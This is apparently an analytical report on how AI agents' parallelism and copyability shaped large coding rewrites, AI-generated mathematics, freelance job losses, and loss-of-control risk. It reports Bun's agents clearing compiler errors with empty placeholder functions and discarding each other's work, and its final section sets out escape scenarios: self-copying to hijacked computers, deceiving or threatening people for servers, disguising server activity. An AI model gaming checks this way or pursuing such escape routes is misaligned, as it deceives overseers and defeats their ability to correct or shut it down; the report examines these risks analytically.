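Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had its own copy of the project. No agent was in charge, and the agents didn't message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software rejected the second claim, and that agent had to pick another task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file. A loop then started a new session with an empty context window to look for the next task.

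The test suite had hundreds of independent tests, so the agents could easily divide the work by each taking a different failing one. Each agent could also tell it had finished when its test passed. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile.

This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one enormous job. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents got no further than one would have. In terms of Amdahl's law, almost none of the work could still be done in parallel.

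Carlini divided the job again with the help of GCC, an established compiler that already builds the kernel correctly. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the agent could move some of those files back to GCC and try again. When one file out of 128 is at fault, halving the number of suspect files each round finds it in seven rounds. Because the selections were random, different agents found different bugs and could fix them at the same time. A few bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs required a further search.

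### What the compiler owed to each advantage

If the 16 agents ran day and night for two weeks, one agent at the same pace would have needed 32 weeks. Working 40-hour weeks, 16 agents would have needed a little over eight weeks, and one agent more than two and a half years. These figures are upper limits, because the agents duplicated some work and may not have run the whole time. Still, parallelism probably saved more time than tirelessness did.

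Faster text generation would have helped much less. The agents produced 140 million output tokens, or about seven per second for each agent if they ran continuously. Models like Opus can write many times faster than that, so the agents must have spent most of their time on other things, such as running tests.

Tool access was essential, since an agent that couldn't run the compiler wouldn't have known whether it worked. Copying meant that Carlini didn't have to recruit 16 compiler engineers. Recall was a weakness. Every session started with no knowledge of the project, so he told the agents to keep detailed progress notes, and he cut the test output to a few lines so that it wouldn't fill the context window. The agents also had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a quick option that ran a random 1 or 10 percent of them, with a different sample for each agent.

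Skill mattered at least as much as any of these advantages. Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models, which could also be copied and run overnight. Those before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real-world program.

The project was also limited by Opus 4.6 itself. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, even after Carlini made the agents test every change more strictly. The compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. On ordinary PC processors, it still needs GCC for one part of the kernel's start-up code, because its own version came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Adding agents doesn't help with bugs that none of them can fix, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed.

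The $20,000 also leaves out Carlini's time, most of which he spent on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He could rely on GCC and existing test suites, whereas a firm that wanted a new kind of program would have to pay for the tests first.

### Rewriting programs that already work

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rejects many memory errors before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents did this in 11 days in May, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports a similar move at GitHub, where the engineer Stephen Toub used agents to rewrite the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent.

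| Project | People | Time | AI bill | Size | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | One researcher | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | 100,000 lines written | Test suites and GCC |
| Bun | One engineer | 11 days | About $165,000 | 535,496 lines translated | Over a million automatic checks |
| GitHub | One engineer for about three weeks, and a team behind him | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | Over 800,000 lines written | Automatic tests and human review |

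At its peak, the Bun project had about 64 agents running at once, in groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote or fixed code, two reviewed the code for mistakes, and the fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. Copying is useful here because a fresh copy isn't already committed to the work it is checking. But because it is a copy of the same model, it may overlook the same things.

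Two minutes into the first full run, the agents were using version-control commands that set aside or discarded each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and spread the agents over four copies of the project. Once the agents had translated all 1,448 files and untangled the dependencies between the parts, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents used these as a task list, much as Carlini's agents had used failing tests. They cleared some errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders instead of repairing them, until Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify.

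An outside analysis of the project's history, kiriz's *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, found that changes typically arrived nine seconds apart and attributed this to how fast the model writes. The short interval seems to come from parallelism instead, because 16 groups were working at once and each averaged one change about every two and a half minutes.

GitHub's rewrite took nine times as long as Bun's and cost less. Toub's team moved one component at a time and released 135 new versions along the way. The projects differ too much for a strict comparison, but running many agents at once seems to have helped Bun finish sooner without lowering the cost. Finishing sooner mattered a lot, because Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features.

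### Who read the code?

Nobody read all of the Bun rewrite, which added about a million lines. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need 84 working weeks to read them once. Sumner read some of the code but relied mainly on Bun's test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so works with either version of the program. He accepted the rewrite once every test had passed on all six platforms, and he checked that the agents hadn't skipped any.

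The tests missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most were in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs an instruction placed inside a certain kind of check, while Rust removes both the check and the instruction from the release version. One feature therefore worked in testing but broke after release. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the old program serves as the specification, but that agents miss the program's hidden behaviour.

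However, Anthropic moved its coding agent, Claude Code, to the new version in June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy.

GitHub advertised its rewrite as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the code to other software, and that no human read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the code arrived in 128 batches. The batches averaged more than 6,000 lines each, which is a lot for anyone to review closely.

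The agents' advantages shrink when people review everything the agents write. The programmer Julien Danjou had a model translate software into Rust, which he was still learning. He estimates that the model could have written the code in a few days, but the project took three weeks to a month because reviewing every change took so long. If the writing took three days out of 25, a model that wrote instantly would have shortened the project by only 12 percent.

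An automatic check isn't enough if a person still directs each step. Willison (2026) quotes the developer who moved part of LibJS, the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird browser, to Rust. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output, which is about as strict as an automatic check can be. But the developer steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, and moving about 25,000 lines took two weeks. Bun's agents got through 27 times as many lines a day. A newer model accounts for some of that difference, but a developer who wanted to direct every agent would have had little use for 64 of them.

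### One model and 4,000 mathematics problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

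The problems were separate, so the agents needed no task locks and no one had to merge their work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the compute behind an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. If failed attempts took as long, one agent working without a break would have needed about 500 days to try all 4,000 problems.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 a result. About one problem in eleven led to a published result, so if failures cost as much as successes, each of the 372 published results cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000. The paper also reports OpenAI's own count, in which the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent.

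Parallelism and copying let one model work on thousands of problems across most areas of mathematics. But OpenAI could also have run its older models 4,000 times, so the decisive reason this one could solve the problems was its greater skill.

### Nine lines instead of 199 pages

If an expert needed a week to check the mathematics in each paper by hand, all 722 papers would take more than 14 working years. At $100 an hour, each check would cost $4,000, at least four times as much as producing the result.

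Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can remove most of that work. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the previous ones. A reader who trusts that program needs to check only that the theorem in Lean matches the theorem in words. One of OpenAI's papers proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

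AI has reduced the work of checking proofs as well as producing them. Translating a proof into Lean, so that a computer can check it, used to take more work than it saved. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, gives 40 hours per textbook page as the traditional figure, which would be about 8,000 hours for a 199-page paper. OpenAI's model took 17 hours to translate its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now check their own papers this way.

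Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 percent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. That fits the idea that Lean catches such mistakes, but it is weak evidence, because three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

Checking that the Lean code states the same theorem as the paper still takes an expert. In about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Xena that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes. One paper settles Lech's conjecture, a question from 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a buyer who looked only for "checked in Lean" would have accepted all of them.

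Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that the Lean version of a proof may not follow the written one, that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation. A reader who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can still rely on the Lean proof, provided the theorem is stated correctly, but one who wants to learn from the written argument has to work through it. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results checked in Lean but doesn't know they are true until he has studied them himself.

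### Why successes make poor samples

People write up projects that worked. Carlini, Sumner and Toub also work for companies that sell the agents they used, or for the parent of such a company, and OpenAI was reporting on its own model. The same authors estimated how long people would have taken to do the work. Such estimates can be badly wrong even when the people making them have nothing to sell. In METR's trial, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

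A project's headline time can also leave out preparation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that in 2024 the software company Asana started moving more than 4,000 test files off an outdated tool. Besides converting tests, Asana spent much of that early phase tidying the code so that people could write better tests in future.

Records that include failures are more informative. OpenAI's figure of 4,000 attempted problems is one example. Another is a ten-month record of GitHub's coding agent, kept by the team behind .NET, Microsoft's software platform. daily.dev, which summarises articles for programmers, reports that the team accepted 535 of the agent's 878 proposed changes. The agent succeeded most often at removing and tidying code (85 percent) and least often at making code run faster (55 percent). Better setup instructions raised its overall success rate from 42 to about 71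 percent. Here too, reviewing code replaced writing it as the bottleneck.

None of the large projects had a comparison group, so the time savings from each advantage have been calculated but not measured. Anthropic could test them by giving the compiler project to teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents, each team with the same total number of tokens. The three runs would cost about $60,000 at $20,000 each, although the single agent might need more than seven months.

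### Work that people would not have done

The Pragmatic Engineer assumes that an engineer is paid $300,000 a year. At that rate, Sumner's three engineers would have cost $900,000, compared with $165,000 for the agents. Sumner writes that his team would never have done the rewrite by hand, so the $735,000 difference isn't money that Bun saved. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) likewise describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

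So neither project directly replaced engineers. Engineer's Codex expects firms to use agents on their backlogs, for improvements that were never worth a week of an engineer's time. Much of agents' work could be of this kind, adding to output without taking work away from people. But the new version of Bun fixes 128 bugs from the old one, and engineers would otherwise have been paid to fix some of them.

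## Freelance spending, hiring and pay: where displacement shows up

Freelance marketplaces are a good place to check whether agents lead firms to buy less human work or only do work that nobody would have paid a person for. Every job has a date, a price and a description, and a client who no longer needs a freelancer stops posting. The records start before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but much of the evidence concerns chatbots rather than agents.

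### Comparing exposed and unexposed work

Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers sort kinds of work by how much of it AI could do, then compare how each kind changed after an AI release. Suppose translators on a platform win 100 contracts a month before ChatGPT and 80 afterwards, while audio producers, whose work ChatGPT can't do, go from 100 to 90. The audio producers' loss stands in for everything else that was happening in the market, so the researchers put ChatGPT's effect at

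$$(80-100)-(90-100) = -10$$

contracts a month, although translators lost 20.

The subtraction is right only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Researchers check whether their trends matched before the release. That helps, but it can't rule out another event after the release that affected one group more. A cut in advertising budgets in 2023, for instance, would have hurt copywriters more than accountants whether or not ChatGPT existed.

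The method also assumes that AI doesn't affect the comparison group. If translators who lose work start bidding for audio jobs, each audio producer wins fewer contracts and the estimated effect on translators comes out too small. Because the method measures only the difference between groups, it also misses any loss that all kinds of work share, so an estimated effect of −10 percent could come from a market that shrank by 30 percent or from one that grew.

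### Early losses on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou made one of the first such comparisons, using Upwork data on freelancers who did writing, proofreading and copy editing. According to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, these freelancers had about 2 percent fewer contracts and 5 percent lower earnings than freelancers in less affected occupations, with larger losses for experienced freelancers. The researchers also found losses among freelancers whose work was exposed to the image generators released in April 2022. Finding losses after a second release date, in a different set of workers, makes a coincidence of timing less likely.

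In its first months, ChatGPT gave clients a passable answer within seconds, at any hour, for almost nothing. It couldn't search the web, open a client's files or run a program, so tool access wasn't what drew clients away from copy editors. Someone pasting in one paragraph didn't have much use for parallelism either.

The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 that found a much larger effect. After ChatGPT's release, posts for easily automated work fell by 21 percent relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for writing jobs fell by 30 percent, software by 21 percent and engineering by 10 percent.

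One study found a 2 percent loss and another found a 21 percent loss. Both can be right, because the first counted contracts and the second counted job posts. Clients leave some posts unfilled, and the least serious posts may have disappeared first. Knowledge at Wharton reports research in which total contracts and earnings held steady. So the early evidence is much firmer on which kinds of work declined than on how much freelancers lost overall.

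### Price counts for more, credentials for less

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) has the longest series, covering 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. An occupation's exposure score is the share of its tasks for which a language model could at least halve the time needed without lowering quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80.

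After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed category fell by about 7.0 percent relative to a category with no exposure. In the last four quarters the gap was 9.6 percent, so it was still widening more than three years later. Models became more skilled, cheaper and better equipped with tools over those years, and the effects of these three changes can't be separated from the trend alone.

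Siddiq and Zhang also studied what clients look for in a freelancer's profile, which they divided into four parts: self-presentation, credentials such as education and past jobs, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. For each quarter, they fitted a statistical model to predict a freelancer's contracts from each of the 16 possible combinations of these parts. They then calculated how much each part changes the prediction on average (its Shapley value). After ChatGPT, the three parts about skill contributed 7.8 percent less in the most exposed category, relative to an unexposed one, and the hourly rate contributed 1.1 percent more.

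The 7.8 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. As Siddiq and Zhang point out, the four contributions add up to the predicted number of contracts, so if contracts fall by 7 percent, the contributions have to fall by roughly that much in total. The rise in price's contribution is stronger evidence because it runs against the general fall, although it had already been changing slightly before ChatGPT.

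They also ran a more direct test, comparing how many contracts went to freelancers with strong and weak profiles. Those with strong profiles had always won more, but in the most exposed category the ratio between the two groups fell by about 6.2 percent relative to an unexposed category, and by 10.3 percent in the last four quarters. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers by 7.9 percent in the last four quarters, though the shift over the whole period is too small to distinguish from zero.

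All the hourly rates date from March 2026. A translator who cut her rate in 2024 and won more work as a result would therefore count as cheap from the start, which would exaggerate the shift. Siddiq and Zhang find that rates change little over time, so the distortion is probably small. The data also omit freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026. If they lost the most work, the true losses are larger.

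Siddiq and Zhang call the pattern commoditization. When any translator can start from a decent machine draft, a client has less reason to pay for the best translator. Copyability would therefore make a freelancer's own skill worth less even if no agent replaced anyone, because every freelancer can rent the same skill. The early Upwork study fits this explanation, since experienced freelancers lost more there. So does research at the Oxford Internet Institute, which found demand moving away from experts in the skills AI can substitute for.

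More competition among freelancers could also make clients more sensitive to price. Upwork (2026) reports that the share of skilled US knowledge workers who freelance rose from 28 to 38 percent in a year. But this growth would produce the same pattern only if the new freelancers had crowded into the most exposed categories, and it came late in the period.

### From freelancers to AI subscriptions

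Records from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, show both what clients stopped buying and what they bought instead. Freelance platforms' records show only the first. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used Ramp's records for firms that had paid a freelance marketplace, such as Upwork or Fiverr, in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66 percent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. By mid-2025, more than half of the firms were spending nothing on freelance marketplaces.

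Some of this would have happened without AI. Stevens chose firms that were using freelancers in early 2022, so the study captured firms leaving the marketplaces but not firms that started using them later. The firms' marketplace spending in dollars didn't shrink until the third quarter of 2024, so much of the earlier fall in its share came from growth in their other spending.

The AI share also rose more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the money for AI must have come from somewhere other than freelancers' fees.

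To estimate how much AI spending replaced each dollar of freelance spending, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers in spring 2022 with firms that had hardly used them. By the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending that went to freelancers had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most reliant group, and the share that went to AI had risen by 0.8 points more. He concludes that these firms spent three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. The figure was 30 cents in the next most reliant group, and he expects the true figure to be between the two.

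The three-cent figure is rough. It implies a 33-fold saving, but Stevens reports 20- to 25-fold, and dividing his 0.8 points by 15 gives about five cents. The comparison is also flawed, because a firm that happened to commission one big freelance project in spring 2022 would be placed in the most reliant group, and its freelance spending would then drop with or without AI. Stevens notes that this group had been spending significantly more at the end of 2021, so the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. If so, AI replaced fewer freelance dollars than he estimates, and the cost per dollar replaced is higher. He also leaves out AI bought from Google and Microsoft, which makes his cost estimate lower still.

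Neither figure includes staff time. Suppose a firm drops $1,000 of freelance work and pays $30 for AI, and its own employee spends ten hours, at $40 an hour, writing prompts and checking the results. The work then costs $430, a 2.3-fold saving, which is far below the ratio in the payment records. Those records also don't show whether AI did the freelancer's old work or the firm stopped having it done.

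### Small jobs, bigger projects and repairs

AI seems to be displacing small freelance jobs first. In June 2025, Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported from Upwork's data that AI was replacing low-complexity, repetitive work. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, reported that by early 2026 Upwork was telling investors that AI had hurt contracts of $500 or less.

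Huxiu also gives figures by level. Entry-level posts on Upwork fell from nearly 15 percent of the total in 2024 to under 9 percent in 2025. Their number then fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, but total posts fell by 19.1 percent, so most of the entry-level decline was part of a general one. Relative to the whole market, entry-level posts fell by about 13 percent.

For 2025, the data company Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork posts and found declines in 11 of 12 categories, including 32 percent for writing, 27 percent for IT and networking, and 20 percent for translation. The counts have no comparison group, so the declines could partly reflect a weak economy or clients moving to other platforms. Higher platform fees would also discourage small jobs the most.

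Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* calls substitution "real, but limited and transitional" and stresses the growth in AI-related work, which is also real. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, demand for freelance services shifts as AI use grows, and AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. In Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), AI-related posts had fixed-price budgets about 52 percent higher than other posts for the same kind of work in the same month. Hourly contracts for AI-related work ran to about 41 percent more hours in their first 90 days, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher.

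So clients are buying larger projects at ordinary rates. AI-related work pays only slightly more per hour than similar jobs. Upwork advertised an hourly premium of more than 40 percent, but that figure compares people who do AI-related work with everybody else, and a software developer would out-earn a data-entry clerk in any case. The two comparisons aren't strictly equivalent, because one uses what freelancers earn and the other uses what clients post.

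The growth may not help the people who lost the small jobs. Huxiu reports that nearly half of AI-related IT posts require expert-level experience. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90 percent in the year to early 2026, while the average payment per contract fell by 13 percent. Total pay in that category therefore rose by about 65 percent.

Some of the new work is repairing AI output. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) relays a Guardian report that listings for this work have risen by 87 percent and that freelancers find the pay on offer too low. The base is unknown, so the increase could be a handful of jobs. Still, it is an example of the work of checking AI output becoming something clients pay for separately. Stevens's data count repairs bought through a marketplace as freelance spending, but leave out the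 time employees spend on the same repairs.

### Young workers on the payroll

Employees are harder to study because firms change their staff slowly and for many reasons. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers held steady. Firms changed headcount much more than pay, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. Excluding technology companies and jobs that people can do from home made little difference to the results.

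The last two checks deal with the obvious rival explanations, a slump in technology hiring and a move of remote work abroad. But exposure scores measure what AI could do in an occupation, and a given employer may not use AI at all. Usage data for Anthropic's Claude suggest a large gap between potential and actual use. AI could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematics, but the data show people using it for only 33 percent.

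Other studies find little effect, or the opposite one. Stevens cites research on American states and industries that found employment and wages rose in more exposed sectors, particularly for younger and better-educated workers. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) argues that early evidence doesn't follow a simple displacement pattern and that exposure shouldn't serve as a forecast. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about exposure is sound.

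Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, measured AI adoption by what firms spend on it instead of using exposure scores. They matched Ramp's payment records for 21,559 American firms with staff numbers that the data company Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles. Firms counted as adopters once they had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Over the next two years, headcount at the third of adopters that spent the most per employee was 10.2 percent higher than at similar firms that hadn't adopted yet, and entry-level headcount was 12.0 percent higher. Their customer service staff grew too. The other two thirds of adopters had no detectable change.

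Adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing, so this does not show that AI creates jobs. Comparing them with later adopters removes part of that difference. But a start-up that has just raised money will buy AI tools and hire people in the same few months, so comparing dates cannot establish whether the tools led to the hiring. The gains were concentrated in information companies.

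The study also can't detect jobs lost at competitors. In a hypothetical market of ten firms with 100 employees each, three adopt AI heavily, win customers from the others and grow to 110 employees, while the other seven shrink to 94. The adopters end up 17 percent larger than the others, but total employment falls from 1,000 to 988.

Heavy adopters could therefore be hiring 22-year-olds even as employment of 22-year-olds as a group falls in exposed occupations. Firms may also be bringing work in-house, with employees using chatbots to do what freelancers used to do. That would explain how Ramp's customers can cut freelancers while adding staff, but the two Ramp studies cover different sets of firms and neither tests this explanation.

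### Why small, well-specified jobs might go first

Ramp's *AI's first substitution* gives two reasons why freelancers lose work first. One is that they are easy to drop, because they get no severance and a company can let a contract lapse. Hui made the same point about Upwork in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023): "There is little friction in this marketplace." This explains well why losses appear among freelancers sooner than among employees. It may also account for some of the payroll evidence, because a firm that stops recruiting graduates doesn't have to dismiss anyone. But it doesn't explain why translators lost more than audio producers or why losses were greatest among small contracts, since a client can drop an audio producer as easily as a translator and a $5,000 contract as easily as a $300 one.

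Ramp's other reason is that freelance jobs are usually well-defined tasks that need little knowledge of the company. An agent that starts without context is at a disadvantage to a colleague, but not to a stranger from Upwork. METR's outside contractors were at a similar disadvantage to the maintainers of its software. Context would also protect a 45-year-old employee better than a 23-year-old. The freelance studies found that experience protected freelancers less than it used to, but this need not contradict the point about context, because most of a freelancer's experience is of a trade and not of a particular client. To test whether context protects freelancers, we would need to know whether clients keep the ones they have worked with ten times and drop the ones they have hired once. Siddiq and Zhang can't check this, because their data don't follow individual clients.

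Ordering makes up a larger share of the total cost of small jobs, because writing a post, comparing proposals and answering questions takes a client about as long for a small job as for a large one. If this takes an hour of a manager's time at $50, a $100 job costs $150 in total and a $5,000 job costs $5,050. An agent that needs five minutes of instructions saves about 31 percent of the total cost of the small job on ordering alone, and less than 1 percent of the large one.

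Small jobs can be quick to check as well. A shop owner can read a product description in a minute, but can't judge a translation into a language she doesn't know. In Vollna's figures, writing fell by more than translation, although translation is more exposed to AI. This could be because writing is easier to check, but it could also be because clients had already moved most simple translations to AI before 2025.

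The arithmetic is similar for instant availability. If finding a freelancer takes a day, an hour's work arrives after 25 hours, and 100 hours of work arrives after 124. An agent that worked at the freelancer's pace but started at once would deliver the first job 25 times sooner and the second only 1.24 times sooner. Clients who cared mainly about the wait would send their urgent jobs to AI first, whatever the size. None of the market studies records deadlines, so we don't know whether clients did this. Surveys of firms that use agents don't settle the question either, because most teams accept a wait of several minutes, which is still nearly instant compared with a day of reading proposals.

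All four explanations may matter less than agents' skill. The few Remote Labor Index projects that agents completed acceptably in 2025 were mostly cheap ones. A client who replaced people wherever the quality was good enough would therefore have dropped small jobs first, without considering context or waiting times. On present evidence, the best explanation for why freelancers lost work before employees did is that they are easier to drop. Skill and the cost of ordering and checking work seem the most likely reasons some freelance jobs went before others, but nobody has measured their effects.

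### Data that would separate the explanations

No market study so far has varied one structural advantage while holding the others fixed. The studies rely on a model's release or a firm's decision to buy one, and in both cases the client gets low prices, quick answers and constant availability together. A platform that sold agents' work alongside freelancers' could vary these one at a time.

| Explanation | What the platform could vary or record | Result that would support it |
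|---|---|---|
| Instant availability | Hold back agents' finished work for a random time, from a minute to two days | Clients return to freelancers as the wait grows |
| Cheap ordering and checking | Give a random half of clients a free expert check of the agent's work | Clients who get the check hand over larger jobs |
| Little need for context | Record how often each client and freelancer have worked together | One-off jobs move to agents before repeat ones |
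| Ease of dropping | Compare freelancers hired by the job with others on six-month contracts for the same work | The second group loses work only when contracts expire |

Each comparison would also need a record of whether the client accepted the work. Without it, a client who went back to a freelancer because they disliked the agent's logo would look like one who left because of the delay. The price would have to stay the same too, since a discount for late delivery would bring back some clients the delay had put off. The delay experiment is the easiest of the four to run, because the platform only has to hold back a finished file.

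## Arguments about which advantages raise the risk of losing control

Loss of control is harder to undo than replacing a freelancer with an agent, because a client who regrets the replacement can hire a freelancer again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, applies the term only to cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

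People could lose control of AI agents in two main ways. In a sudden loss, a system escapes correction, for example by copying itself to computers that its owner can't switch off. In a gradual loss, people hand over work and decisions because agents are cheaper, until they can no longer take them back. A sudden loss also requires a system whose aims lead it to act against its operators' wishes. None of the six advantages gives a system such aims, so the arguments about sudden loss concern how much harm a system could do if it had them.

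### Copies that are hard to remove

Switching off a harmful program works well if only one copy is running. If the program has spread to 12,000 places, shutting down 99.9 percent of the copies leaves 12, and any of them can start spreading again.

The figure of 12,000 is Sotala's 2012 estimate for a digital mind that breaks into other people's computers. He started from the largest size reported for a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which was 350,000 machines. To estimate their power, he used Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science. Its 290,000 machines performed about $10^{15}$ operations a second. He assumed that future computers would be a hundred times as powerful and that a mind needs $10^{13}$ operations a second, which gives

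$$\frac{350{,}000}{290{,}000}\times\frac{100\times 10^{15}}{10^{13}}\approx 12{,}000$$

Each copy would need about 29 computers, but the estimate varies widely with its inputs. Sotala also cites a finding that botnets rarely have more than a few thousand effective members, and 3,000 machines would run only about 100 copies. The full botnet couldn't run even one uploaded human mind, which he expects to need at least $10^{18}$ operations a second.

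His assumptions about computing power have held up fairly well. The graphics chip in an ordinary laptop now exceeds the power he assumed for each machine. A language model needs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, and many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs about $10^{13}$ operations a second, which matches his figure.

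But the estimate leaves out memory. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters in total, each parameter takes up one byte, and each hijacked computer can spare 8 gigabytes. One copy then needs 125 computers, and the botnet holds 2,800 copies. For every token, the computers also have to pass their results from one to the next over the internet. If each step takes 40 milliseconds, one token takes five seconds, and a 300-word message takes more than half an hour. The same computers could write many messages at once, so hijacked home computers would give the system parallelism but not speed.

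Copies of a leading model need data-centre chips to run fast, and those chips are scarce and have owners. Carl Shulman said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in June 2023 that software can be copied freely but every extra machine costs money. An escaped system could rent chips if it earned enough. But if copying pushes pay down to the cost of hardware, as Hanson expects, the system would barely cover the rent unless it stole money or computing time.

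The owners of AI systems may do most of the copying. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates that the hardware needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He argues that if so many AIs worked together against people, they could win without being smarter than people.

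In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects a smaller number, millions of copies by about 2027. AI Impacts' older *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* estimates that, under middling assumptions about the brain's computing power, all the world's computers at the time could have run only about a hundred or a thousand extra minds. These numbers depend mainly on how much compute a mind needs.

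Karnofsky considers the objection that people could unplug the servers. He replies that AIs could persuade or threaten people into renting other servers for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work. Either plan requires skill at deception as well as copyability, and someone may notice it in progress. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he points out that revolutions can also go from quiet to open fighting very quickly.

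### Shared aims and shared flaws

Large groups of self-interested people find it hard to work together, because each member can leave the effort to the others. Sotala argues that AI copies with identical goals wouldn't have this problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their best one to three AIs, almost everything depends on the values of about ten minds.

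Copies of an AI agent can be dangerous together even without a common plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way, although there is little evidence of this from real use so far.

Copying also makes a system easier to test. Shulman suggested in 2010 that developers could learn an uploaded mind's loyalties by exhaustively testing copies of it in staged situations. Unlike an employer testing a job applicant, a developer can offer a bribe to 10,000 fresh copies of a model, varying the details, and will almost certainly see a fault that appears once in a thousand runs. The developer can then apply one correction to every copy it operates, but not to copies that have escaped or that others have downloaded.

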